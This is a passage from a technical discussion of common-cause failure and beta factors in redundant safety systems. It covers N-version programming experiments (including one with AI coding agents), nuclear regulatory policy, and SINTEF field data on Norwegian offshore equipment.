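In 1986 the theory gained strong experimental support. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program in Pascal, and told them not to discuss the work. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, using fifteen conditions, most of them geometrical.

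Every version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

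Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these inputs eight versions failed. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives 127 as the number expected if versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson calculated that the excess was about 100 standard deviations.

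The results for individual pairs are even more awkward for β. Each pair below has one version from Virginia and one from Irvine:

| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Joint failures | Share of the Virginia version's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323) | No. 20 (936) | 323 | 100% |
| No. 7 (71) | No. 12 (427) | 71 | 100% |
| No. 8 (323) | No. 11 (554) | 58 | 18% |
| No. 3 (2,297) | No. 22 (9,656) | 52 | 2.3% |
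| No. 6 (1,149) | No. 20 (936) | 3 | 0.3% |
| No. 9 (53) | No. 20 (936) | 0 | 0% |

All these pairs had the same specification, language and isolation rules, so a checklist would have given them almost the same score, yet the observed equivalent of β ranges from 0 to 100%. If versions 8 and 20 had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

Reading the code would not have shown how often the versions would fail together either, because the same mistake can produce almost no overlap in failures or complete overlap. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is not true at the computer's limited precision. This mistake made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more of them failed on the same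 input only eight times. Two other faults involved three points on a straight line, which form an angle of zero or 180 degrees depending on which point is the vertex. Two programmers each handled only one of these cases. One version failed 231 times, including on all 37 inputs where the other failed.

### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, and that a disciplined process with thorough testing would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, in which pairs of programmers wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

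Knight and Leveson made several convincing points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about five years after their first results. Counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the UCLA group had not published failure rates for its six versions. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity than Knight and Leveson's six-page specification.

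The critics had a stronger case about scale. Knight and Leveson's programs were a few hundred lines long, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. The million inputs all represented unusual events. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that N-version programming fails. In their data, groups of three versions with majority voting failed on average 4 times in 100,000, compared with 70 times for single versions.

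The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic held that a voting system fails only if a majority of versions give the same wrong answer, since the voter can detect any other disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Which view is right depends on the application. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the results differed. Stopping is safe for a train, but an aircraft in flight usually has no equivalent safe state.

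Later experiments support the original finding. A NASA project whose team included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected 20 versions from four universities and ran them on 921,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson report that the results also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, and that voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code in place of the students. They used the original specification, 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

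Most of the faulty versions made the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using a different programming language, which many checklists would count as diversity, often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in which the two versions were in different languages and each failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, while 40 showed no positive correlation between their failures.

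Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the single-version average comes from one version that failed 10,469 times, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Voting helped much less against the common mistake. In almost a third of the 17,296 possible groups, at least two members failed on the same input, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

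### American rules for nuclear plants

American regulators have mostly avoided needing a β by assuming that the shared failure happens. A presentation by the NRC quotes its 1993 policy, which requires an applicant to assess the diversity and defence in depth of a digital system. (Defence in depth means successive layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to an accident.) The applicant must analyse each postulated common-mode failure for each event in the plant's safety analysis. If the plant can't cope without the system, the usual remedy has been a diverse backup.

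This leaves open how different the backup must be. The NRC's earlier method was difficult to apply, and applicants tended to rely on using different people because that involved the least regulatory uncertainty. In 2010, the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, also known as NUREG/CR-7007, set out to answer the question "how much diversity is enough?" It describes three strategies:

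- Strategy A combines fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment.
- Strategy B combines different approaches within one technology, such as a general-purpose microprocessor and a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits the designer configures).
- Strategy C combines variations of one approach, such as Pentium and PowerPC microprocessors.

Each strategy adds other kinds of diversity to this basic choice, and an appendix gives a scoring tool for comparing a proposed design with others. The researchers, mostly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, based the strategies on expert knowledge and practice in nuclear plants abroad and in industries such as aviation and railways. A good score therefore shows that a design resembles what experienced engineers have accepted elsewhere. Unlike the checklist in IEC 61508, the tool does not turn the score into a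 failure probability, so it avoids the claim that critics object to most. But nobody has shown that designs with higher scores have fewer joint failures, and an analogue and a digital system can both follow the same mistaken specification.

The NRC has since changed its policy to allow arguments about risk. In April 2022, Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, sent the agency an industry white paper on the policy from the Nuclear Energy Institute. That August, Dorman (2022), then the agency's executive director for operations, asked the Commission in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* to let applicants use risk-informed approaches for all types of nuclear plant, including the option of providing no diverse automatic backup. The Commission issued its decision on 25 May 2023, according to the NRC's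 *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2022 Commission Papers*. Veil's staff memorandum, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, explained the change to reviewers.

The current guidance for reviewers is Revision 9 of the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, released on 1 May 2024. It brings specialists in risk assessment into the review alongside those in reactor systems and human factors. Some uncertainties remain. In its responses to public comments, the NRC agreed with a commenter that the guidance used terms such as "digital safety system" and "digital technology" inconsistently. The same commenter found the process for deciding a system's safety significance confusing.

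A risk-informed argument doesn't always need a β. Bao and colleagues describe a bounding method that the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed in 2021. The analyst assumes that the whole digital system fails with probability 1 and calculates how much this raises the frequency of core damage. Suppose an upset requires the system once in 1,000 years, and the plant's other protections fail once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the digital system never works, this sequence damages the core only once in a million years, so a diverse backup can't reduce the risk by more than that.

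### A British limit on what a system can claim

British regulators have limited the reliability a designer may claim for a single software-based system. The primary protection system at the Sizewell B reactor had a target PFD of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood and colleagues report that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate accepted a claim of only 10⁻³, after an analysis showed the risk to the public would still be tolerable.

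The limit is close to what engineers can test. If a system's true PFD is p, the probability that it handles n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the PFD is no worse than p, testers need this probability to be 1% or less, which requires about 4.6/p demands without a failure. That is 4,600 demands for 10⁻³ and 46,000 for 10⁻⁴. Engineers completed the longer test for the Sizewell system. They can also test a redundant system as a whole this way. Joint failures then count towards its PFD, so nobody has to estimate β.

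Testing soon becomes impractical as targets get stricter. Showing a PFD of 10⁻⁶ would take 4.6 million demands, and showing the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take over 500,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence at such levels, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. A designer therefore can't claim a PFD of 10⁻⁶ for a pair of systems just because each has a PFD of 10⁻³.

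### Diversity with an unmeasured benefit

Rules without a β can be expensive, because a diverse second system needs its own design, testing, spare parts and training. Bao and colleagues object that, under the usual approach, designers add diversity to deal with every common-cause failure they identify, even those that hardly affect the frequency of core damage. The bounding method can show that a particular backup is unnecessary, but it can also make a good digital system look as bad as one that never works. Bao and colleagues would rather estimate the probability of software failures, including shared ones.

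It is also unclear whether a second version is the best use of the money. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. That is a worthwhile gain, but more testing of a single version might have achieved as much or run into diminishing returns. Knight and Leveson noted that almost none of the university experiments had compared N-version programming with alternatives such as better testing or formal verification.

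Aircraft makers have reached different conclusions about diverse software. Airbus used it in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340, though certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted their communication with systems engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. If most shared failures come from the requirements, Boeing's choice could well be safer, but neither company could have used a diversity score to find out which choice was safer.

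An analyst who declines to estimate β must still judge how likely joint failures are. Assuming that every redundant channel fails is in effect using a β of 100%, and accepting a diverse backup without further questions treats the chance of a joint failure as negligible. In Knight and Leveson's data, some pairs of programs came close to each extreme, but many fell in between. The critics have a good case that a checklist can't tell these pairs apart. Their argument supports limiting claims and testing whole systems directly, but it doesn't show how much diversity is worth buying.

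## Whether scored beta factors match failures in the field

Valves and transmitters fail often enough that engineers can check the β values they use for hardware against plant records. Sceptics say that β is judgement presented as measurement, because an assessor arrives at the percentage by adding up opinions about training and cable routes. In a 2015 study for the research institute SINTEF, Hauge and colleagues compared the β values in use on Norwegian oil and gas installations with the failures recorded there.

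### Twelve thousand maintenance notifications

Until then, the β values for petroleum equipment had come mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. The researchers reviewed about 12,000 notifications from six installations, covering three to four years at each. Notifications are the records plant staff create when they find something wrong with equipment. At each installation, the researchers spent three to five days classifying the failures with staff who knew its instruments, valves and process. If a notification was vague, they could look for more detail in the maintenance system or call in a company specialist.

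They counted failures as common-cause when components of the same type failed from the same root cause and the failures were discovered together, usually in the same test. Among about 14,200 components of 13 equipment types, they found 800 dangerous undetected failures, 213 of which belonged to 56 common-cause events. Plant staff had not recognised many of these events as common-cause failures, even when the same fault had appeared in repeated tests.

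The researchers then suggested new values of β to replace those in SINTEF's 2013 data handbook, a main source for reliability calculations in the Norwegian industry:

| Equipment | Undetected failures | Of these, in shared events | β in 2013 handbook | β suggested in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
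| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

(Blowdown valves release gas from a section of the plant in an emergency, and fire dampers close ventilation ducts.)

Every suggested value is at least twice the old one and above 10%, the highest value the IEC 61508 checklist can give for sensors and valves. Hauge and colleagues reported in a 2016 journal article that the new values are also higher than those in many other data sources. With β at 15%, the pair of pressure transmitters from the first section has a PFD of 6.8 × 10⁻⁴. This is 6.5 times lower than the PFD of a single transmitter, compared with 18 times lower when β is 5%.

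This is good evidence that the checklist's ceiling is too low for some installations. It is weaker evidence about the scoring itself, because the researchers compared their results with handbook values, not with checklist scores for the same six installations. For shutdown valves, the estimated β ranged from 5% at one installation to 40% at another, and at one installation every undetected fire-damper failure belonged to a shared event. A checklist that could distinguish the 5% installation from the 40% one would be valuable even if all its values were too low. Testing whether Annex D can do this would require scoring each installation before looking at its failures.

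### Three estimates from the same transmitters

The suggested values also depend on how Hauge and colleagues turned counts into percentages. They illustrate this by calculating β in three ways for level transmitters, which measure how full a vessel is. The six installations had 346 of these transmitters, with 54 undetected failures. Of these failures, 41 were single and 13 occurred in three shared events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters.

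The simplest estimator divides the failures in shared events by all failures:

β₁ = 13 / 54 = 24%

This matches Fleming's definition if every shared event disables all the transmitters in a redundant group.

The second estimator, which like the first comes from American nuclear guidance, counts each shared event as exactly two failures:

β₂ = (2 × 3) / (41 + 2 × 3) = 13%

It treats every shared event as the loss of one pair, so the event with nine failures has the same weight as each event with two.

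The third comes from SINTEF's own reliability method, in which β is the probability that a particular second component has failed from the same cause, given that a particular first one has. If an event disables Y of the n components in a group, then for each failed component a fraction (Y − 1)/(n − 1) of the others have failed too. Averaging this over all 54 failed transmitters gives

β₃ = Σ Y(Y − 1) / ((n − 1) Σ Y) = (9 × 8 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 54) = 18%

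The 8 in the denominator is n − 1, where n is the assumed number of transmitters in each redundant group. The records did not show which transmitters belonged to the same group, so the researchers assumed that every group had as many transmitters as the largest event involved, which was 9. They warn that the estimator is sensitive to this choice. If every group had 15 transmitters, β₃ would be 10%. If every group had 30, which is about the number of level transmitters on the smallest installation, β₃ would be 4.9%, below the old handbook value.

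Groups of unequal size widen the range further. The estimator then weights each event by Y/n. If all 41 single failures happened in pairs and each shared event disabled its whole group, the estimate is 13%, equal to β₂. If the single failures happened in groups of nine and the two double failures each disabled a pair, the estimate is 40%.

Most of the disagreement between the three estimates comes from one event, in which nine transmitters used a measuring principle that did not suit their application. Without that event, there would be 45 failures, four of them shared, and the largest event would be a double failure. All three estimators would then give 8.9%.

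Three events is also a very small sample. If shared events occur at random, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.8 to 7.8 (a 90% range), which puts β₂ between 4% and 27%. This range includes both the old value of 6% and the new one of 15%, so the level transmitter data alone can't show that the handbook was wrong. Shutdown valves had 12 shared events, and the same calculation gives 6% to 16%, which only just excludes the old 5%. The case for higher values is more convincing because the estimates are higher than the old values in all seven equipment groups, although the groups come from the same six installations and share some maintenance crews.

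Even a well-measured β for pairs would not determine the risk of large events. Lagos and Ávila gave several failure models the same pairwise β and applied them to systems of 30 components. In their most stressed scenario, the average number of components lost at the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. An estimate of 18% for two level transmitters is therefore a poor guide to how often nine will fail together.

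### Counting across a whole plant

Defenders of lower values can argue that these counts overstate β for any one redundant pair, because the researchers counted shared failures across a whole plant. Many shutdown and blowdown valves have no redundant partner, but the researchers still counted a shared event when two of them on neighbouring sections failed from the same cause. Suppose nine vessels each have one level transmitter of an unsuitable type and a second that works on another principle. If a design error disables all nine unsuitable transmitters, every vessel still has a working instrument, but β₁ includes all nine failures as common-cause failures. Hauge and colleagues accept this point and describe β₁ as rather conservative.

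The reply is less effective against β₃, which already discounts events that affect only part of a group. With n at 9, each transmitter in a double failure counts as only one-eighth of a shared failure. Using a larger n would reduce β₃ further, but it would also mean assuming that a shared event is no more likely to affect a transmitter's redundant partner than a transmitter at the other end of the plant. The partner is usually the same model on the same vessel, and the shared events mostly affected components close to each other. The 4.9% for groups of 30 is therefore probably too low for a real pair of identical transmitters.

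Plant-wide counts are also useful for valves that are not redundant with each other. In a fire, operators may need to blow down several sections at once, so the chance that several single valves fail together affects the safety of the plant.

Other counting choices raise or lower β. The researchers left out failures that had the same cause but were discovered at different times, such as five level transmitters whose sensing lines froze on separate occasions. They also left out 34 failures of an old type of flame detector on one installation, although they acknowledge that these could have counted as one shared event caused by poor design. Counting them that way would raise β₁ for fire detectors from 29% to 54%, but β₂ only from 26% to 28%.

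On the other hand, some of the events may not have had a shared cause. In seven of the 11 events for pressure safety valves, neighbouring valves failed in the same test and no cause was recorded. Five of these involved only two valves. If all 2,356 valves had stood in pairs, with annual tests and independent failures, chance would have produced about one double failure in the period. Five is well above that, but one or two could be coincidences. At some plants, testers also judged whether a safety valve had opened by listening for it, and recorded a failure if they could not tell. Two working valves in a noisy area could therefore have been recorded as a common-cause failure.

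### Design mistakes in the count

The field values also cover more kinds of failure than the checklist values. Annex D's low values are intended for designs that also follow the rest of the standard, while SINTEF's researchers counted shared failures from every cause, including mistakes that the rest of the standard is meant to prevent.

For shutdown valves, their descriptions are detailed enough to show how much this matters. Five of the 12 shared events were plainly design errors:

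- 19 valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections.
- 11 valves were of a type that fails open, in places that needed valves that fail closed.
- Six valves were unsuitable for their intended use and degraded immediately.
- Four valves had actuators that could not close them without help from the pipeline pressure.
- Two valves corroded because the designers had chosen the wrong material.

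These events account for 42 of the 68 shared failures. Without them, β₁ falls from 24% to 11% and β₂ from 10% to 6%. The 6% is close to the old handbook value, and both reduced values are within or near the checklist's range. Annex D may be roughly right about the failures it is meant to cover.

An operator needs the valve to close whatever the category of the fault. Most of the equipment in the study had a SIL, so its designers should have been working to standards meant to prevent design errors. No other term in the PFD calculation includes these errors, so if an engineer leaves them out of β, the calculated PFD will be lower than the plant's actual PFD. A value like 12% is therefore more realistic for predicting performance in service. A manufacturer who wants a figure for the device alone can reasonably use a lower value, and the researchers split the causes into categories partly to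 allow this.

The reviews also cast doubt on the credit that Annex D gives for diagnostics, which depends on a prompt response to alarms. Plants usually repaired detected failures within a few days, but some waited several weeks. The worked score for two transmitters assumed eight-hour repairs, and shared failures that diagnostics detect added 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the PFD. With three-week repairs, they would add 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is still less than a tenth of the contribution from undetected shared failures.

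### The current handbook value

SINTEF's revised handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), gives a β of 8% for shutdown valves, between the 2013 value of 5% and the 2015 value of 12%. This appears to be SINTEF's current value, since its web page *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment*, updated in December 2024, still presents the 2021 edition as the new handbook.

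The difference between 8% and 12% is large enough to change a SIL. With the 2021 failure rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and annual tests, a pair of shutdown valves of which either can stop the flow has these PFDs:

| β | PFD of the pair | SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (2013 handbook) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 8% (2021 handbook) | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 12% (2015 study) | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2 |

Ottermo and colleagues say the new β values are based on the same review of 12,000 notifications. They list no other field study of common-cause failures among the handbook's changes, so the reduction from 12% to 8% probably comes from reinterpreting the same events, not from new evidence about them.

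The failure rates changed even more than β. The 2015 study recorded 279 undetected failures of shutdown valves in 25 million hours of operation, or about 11 per million hours. The 2021 handbook records 248 in 92 million hours, or 2.7 per million. Part of the gap may come from differences between the plants, and part from the treatment of valves that close too slowly, which made up more than half of the valve failures in the 2015 study. Multiplying the failure rate by β gives 1.3 shared failures per million hours from the 2015 figures (β = 12%) and 0.22 from the 2021 figures (β = 8%). The change in β accounts for only a small part of this sixfold difference.

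To calculate its failure rate, the handbook gives only a quarter of the normal weight to data from two plants with an unusually large number of failures, which lowers the effective count from 248 to 215. It explains that such outliers typically have a specific systematic cause that keeps recurring, or uncertain classifications. The weighting is sensible for estimating the performance of a typical plant, but it matters for β because recurring systematic causes also produce many common-cause failures. It therefore reduces the influence of the plants where such failures are probably most frequent.

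### Causes on railways and offshore

A checklist could give the right average β and still award points for the wrong defences. In the railway comparison that Govardhan Rao and two co-authors published in 2025, operational factors were the main contributors to shared failures, whereas the standard emphasises defences in the design. If railways are typical, a designer can collect most of the available points without addressing the main causes of shared failures.

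The petroleum data support this for some equipment but not for all. Hauge and colleagues divided the causes for each type of equipment into three categories, counting location as part of design:

| Equipment | Design | Environment | Operation, maintenance and modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire dampers | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Shutdown valves | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Level transmitters | 40% | 25% | 35% |
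| Flame detectors | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Pressure transmitters | 25% | 35% | 40% |

These shares depend on subjective weights given to the shared events and to single failures that could have spread, so small differences mean little. Still, the dampers and valves had many design problems, so a checklist that emphasises design suits them reasonably well, though it suits pressure transmitters less well.

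The pressure transmitters had four shared events, which affected 13 transmitters. Five were wrongly calibrated because the measuring principle was unclear, three had their measuring range set the wrong way round, three had clogged tubing, and two gave low readings for unknown reasons. Eight of the 13 failures came from mistakes in calibration or set-up. In the worked score for a pair of pressure transmitters, 20 of the 44 points came from environmental testing and 5 from training for maintainers. Testing for heat and vibration would not have prevented any of those eight failures.

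In railway research, Govardhan Rao describes the checklist's estimates of β as often conservative, meaning too high, while SINTEF's petroleum data suggest that they are too low. Both could be right, because the standard applies one set of points to every industry, and even within the Norwegian petroleum industry β for the same kind of valve varied by a factor of eight. SINTEF's finding is easier to check because its report lists the events behind each estimate.

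### Agreement between analysts

If β is largely judgement, it matters whether different people make the same judgement. A direct test would have several assessors score the same installation independently and compare their scores. In SINTEF's reviews, a group of specialists instead discussed each failure until they settled on one classification. This probably improved the classifications, but it left no record of how much the specialists would have differed on their own.

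The study suggests where assessors are likely to disagree. Hauge and colleagues consider some of the questions in IEC 61508 too general to answer easily during design. Two assessors may then have to guess how a future operator will train its technicians, and could easily guess differently. SINTEF's change from 12% to 8% also shows that specialists who start from the same field study can reach values that differ enough to change a SIL.

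A useful study of agreement between assessors would compare their answers to each checklist question, not only the final β. The score bands are wide, so assessors can disagree on many questions and still reach the same β, while a single disagreement near a band's boundary can change it. Comparing answers would also show which questions need clearer wording.

### What is measured and what is chosen

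The failure rate λ has the most data behind it of any part of the calculation. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that analysts usually have a large dataset on individual component failures and a much smaller one on joint failures. The 800 failures and 56 shared events in the SINTEF study fit this pattern. These counts are measurements, although people had to decide what qualified as a failure and as a shared cause.

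Calculating a β from the counts requires conventions, such as treating every event as a double failure or every group as having nine members. If analysts state their conventions, others can recalculate β with different ones, as they can in the level-transmitter example. Applying a β for pairs to a whole class of equipment is also a convention, and a rough one, given the spread between plants.

Many β values in everyday use are conventions that are not derived from counts of failures. According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, the company's software for SIL calculations uses a β of 10% by default. The industry association Offshore Norge (2020) assumes 10% for ballast pumps in its guideline on IEC 61508, and its calculations for redundant processors imply about 5%. American nuclear data give a β of 1% to 2% for electric pumps that fail to start.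 Ballast pumps work under different conditions, and the guideline's figure also covers their engines and generators, so 10% may still be reasonable for them.

A high default β is not always cautious, either. Offshore Norge bases its minimum SILs on the PFD the industry can achieve for common safety functions, calculated from typical failure data. Its guideline warns that pessimistic failure rates would make the achievable PFD look worse and so weaken the requirement. The same reasoning applies to a pessimistic β.

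Analysts use judgement again when they adjust the calculated values. For fire dampers, β₃ was 37%, but Hauge and colleagues suggested 20% because they considered the observed values very high. For temperature and flow transmitters, β₃ was 33%, based on only 14 failures, and they used the 15% chosen for the other transmitters. Both decisions are defensible with so little data. Readers can see both adjustments because the report prints the estimates next to the suggested values, whereas Annex D does not show how its points were derived.

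The criticism of β is therefore fair for the checklist but only partly fair for SINTEF's values, which are based on events that other people can count again. SINTEF's researchers also propose combining the two approaches. They start with an average β from field data and adjust it for each plant using an equipment-specific checklist whose weights come from the recorded causes of failure. The result still involves judgement, but it can be corrected over time using the plant's own failure data.

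This correction would be slow. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a plant whose designers assumed a β of 10% for shutdown valves and which then has no shared failures in ten years. They would reduce the estimate somewhat, but not to zero. Suppose the original 10% deserves as much weight as 20 observed failures, two of them shared. Another 20 failures, none shared, would then bring β down to 5%. At the handbook's failure rate, a plant with 100 shutdown valves would take about ten years to have that many failures. At the time of their report, operators were not making such updates, although IEC 61508 requires operators to verify during operation that their safety functions still meet the required SIL.

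## Attempts to quantify common-cause failure in software

Plant operators can correct a β for valves as failures accumulate. This is rarely possible for software, because programmers normally remove a fault once it has caused a failure. Two groups have still tried to quantify shared software failures. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and two universities rewrote Humphreys' scoring table for software. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby instead looked for a kind of redundant pair whose joint PFD an assessor can bound without knowing how strongly the channels' failures are correlated.

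### A failure probability from the quality of development

Bao and colleagues applied the Idaho method to a digital reactor trip system with four divisions, each with its own sensors. In every division, two bistable processors compare the readings with trip limits. Sixteen logic processors then vote on the results. All processors of the same type run the same software.

The method starts with the probability that the software in one processor fails. Test results are scarce, so the researchers assume that software failures originate in human mistakes during development. They use human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes in a given task, to find the probability that undetected faults remain in the program. Then they scale it:

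P(software failure) = φ × P(undetected faults)

The ratio φ comes from similar existing systems. In an invented example, those systems fail once in 10,000 demands and have a 50% chance of containing undetected faults, so φ is 2 × 10⁻⁴. A better-developed program with a 25% chance of faults then gets a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For the bistable processors, Bao and colleagues calculated 1.871 × 10⁻⁴, and they assumed the same value for the logic processors.

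Since only a faulty program can fail, φ is in effect the probability that a faulty program fails on a given demand. The method therefore assumes that faults in the new program are as easy to trigger as faults in the older ones. This is a strong assumption, given that two faulty versions written from one specification in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed 53 and 9,656 times on the same million inputs, a 180-fold difference. Such an estimate is far too imprecise to justify four significant figures.

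### The rewritten table

The next step is to divide this probability between single and shared failures. Shorthill and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Bao's, raised the upper limit of Humphreys' table from 30% to 99.9% because they expected redundant processors with identical software to fail mostly together. They also gave the largest weights to diversity and separation. They renamed separation "input similarity" because, they argue, distance between two processors affects their software only if it changes the conditions in which the software runs.

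As in Humphreys' table, A is the worst grade and E the best, but the assessor divides the total score by 100,000. The last column gives the grades for all eight bistable processors as one group:

| Factor | A | B | C | D | E | Case study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 23,976 | 4,265 | 759 | 135 | 24 | A |
| Input similarity | 23,976 | 4,265 | 759 | 135 | 24 | A+ |
| Operator interaction | 11,988 | 2,132 | 379 | 67 | 12 | C |
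| Tests | 11,988 | 2,132 | 379 | 67 | 12 | C |
| Understanding of the design | 7,992 | 1,422 | 253 | 45 | 8 | A |
| Analysis | 7,992 | 1,422 | 253 | 45 | 8 | D |
| Safety culture | 6,993 | 1,244 | 221 | 39 | 7 | E |
| Environmental control | 4,995 | 888 | 158 | 28 | 5 | D |
| **Total** | **99,900** | **17,770** | **3,161** | **561** | **100** | **42,918** |
| **β** | **99.9%** | **17.8%** | **3.2%** | **0.6%** | **0.1%** | **42.9%** |

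(An A+ scores 10,112 for either of the top two factors, and diversity also has a B+, which scores 1,799.)

The two processors within a division share all their inputs, so their grade for input similarity drops to A and their β is 56.8%. Each processor belongs to both groups, and the method adds the two values. That leaves 0.3% of its software failures as independent:

| Software failure disables | Bistable processors | Logic processors |
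|---|---|---|
| Every processor of the type | 8.03 × 10⁻⁵ (43%) | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ (57%) |
| Both processors in one division | 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ (57%) | – |
| One processor only | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ (0.3%) | 8.09 × 10⁻⁵ (43%) |

The logic processors all receive the same inputs, so the researchers treated them as a single group.

### Checking the table against a known case

Shorthill and colleagues chose the range and the weights, which nobody had observed, to suit software with little diversity. They then report that the large share of common-cause failures matches their assumptions, but those assumptions made this result almost inevitable.

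Even without data, we know that identical programs with identical inputs should have a β of 100%, apart from the effect of small differences in timing. The case study describes the logic processors this way, but the table gives them a β of 57%, and would give 48% if the other six factors all had the best grade. Both values are too low, so the error is in the unsafe direction. Good training and careful analysis may make the program less likely to contain a fault, but they can't stop a fault that is present from affecting every copy.

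The independent shares are also in the wrong order. The method gives the bistable processors 0.3% independent failures and the logic processors 43%, but the bistable processors should have more chances to fail alone because they receive different inputs in different divisions. Their share is so low because they belong to two groups and the method subtracts both values of β from 100%. If testing had been rated B instead of C in both groups, the two values would have added up to 103%, and the researchers would have had to scale them down.

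Small differences in grading also change the results considerably. Shorthill and colleagues grade input similarity by the ratio of input sources to processors. Four sources for eight processors gives 0.5, which they grade A+, although their scoring guide appears to assign it a B when the software is not diverse. Grading it B lowers β for all eight processors to 37% and raises the independent share from 0.3% to 6%.

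### Why software hardly affects the result

Bao and colleagues put these numbers into a fault tree for the whole trip system and obtained a failure probability of 1.27 × 10⁻⁶. Over 95% of it comes from control rods jamming at the same time. The other significant contributions come from hardware and operators, and software contributes less than 0.1%.

The study attributes the small contribution of software failure to the highly redundant design and the reliability of the digital components, but redundancy can't explain it. The probability that software disables all sixteen logic processors is 1.06 × 10⁻⁴, more than 80 times the total failure probability of the system. Software can contribute so little only if the fault tree credits other ways of tripping the reactor, and these must fail less than about once in every 80,000 times that software disables the processors. The low result therefore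 depends on how independent these backups are from the processors, which is also a question of common-cause failure.

β itself has little influence. Setting it to 100% for both types of processor would roughly double the software's contribution, to less than 0.2% of the total. The estimate of 1.871 × 10⁻⁴ matters much more. Under a bounding assumption, in which the software always fails, its contribution would be about 5,000 times larger.

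An analyst could therefore sensibly use the method to find out which shared failures would matter to the plant whether β is high or low. If a conclusion still holds with β at 100%, the analyst doesn't need to justify the estimate of 43%. But the calculation can't establish that the software fails only once in 5,300 demands. Testers could check that figure directly, since about 25,000 demands without a failure, roughly half the number in the Sizewell B test, would support it with 99% confidence. The split between single and shared failures would be harder to check, because testers would need to observe hundreds of failures and programmers would want to correct the software after the first.

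### The case for a number

The Idaho researchers have a good reason for wanting to quantify software common-cause failure. Under bounding assumptions, a system with two divisions looks the same as one with four, and a designer can't tell whether diverse software helps more between divisions or within them. Bao and colleagues also want to show what a plant gains by replacing analogue equipment. In their model, the new digital systems reduce the frequency of core damage after ordinary plant upsets from 1.07 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year. An analyst who assumed that the digital systems always fail would miss this gain.

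Some of the gain may come from the modelling, though, because the comparison is between a rough figure for one design and a detailed calculation for another. The old model represented the failure of the system that starts emergency cooling as one common-cause event with a probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴. The new model replaces that event with a fault tree, which gives 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The table also can't settle the design questions that motivated it, such as whether to pay for diverse software or for separate inputs. Both are worth 24 percentage points of β in the table because the researchers gave them equal weights.

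### Later versions and validation

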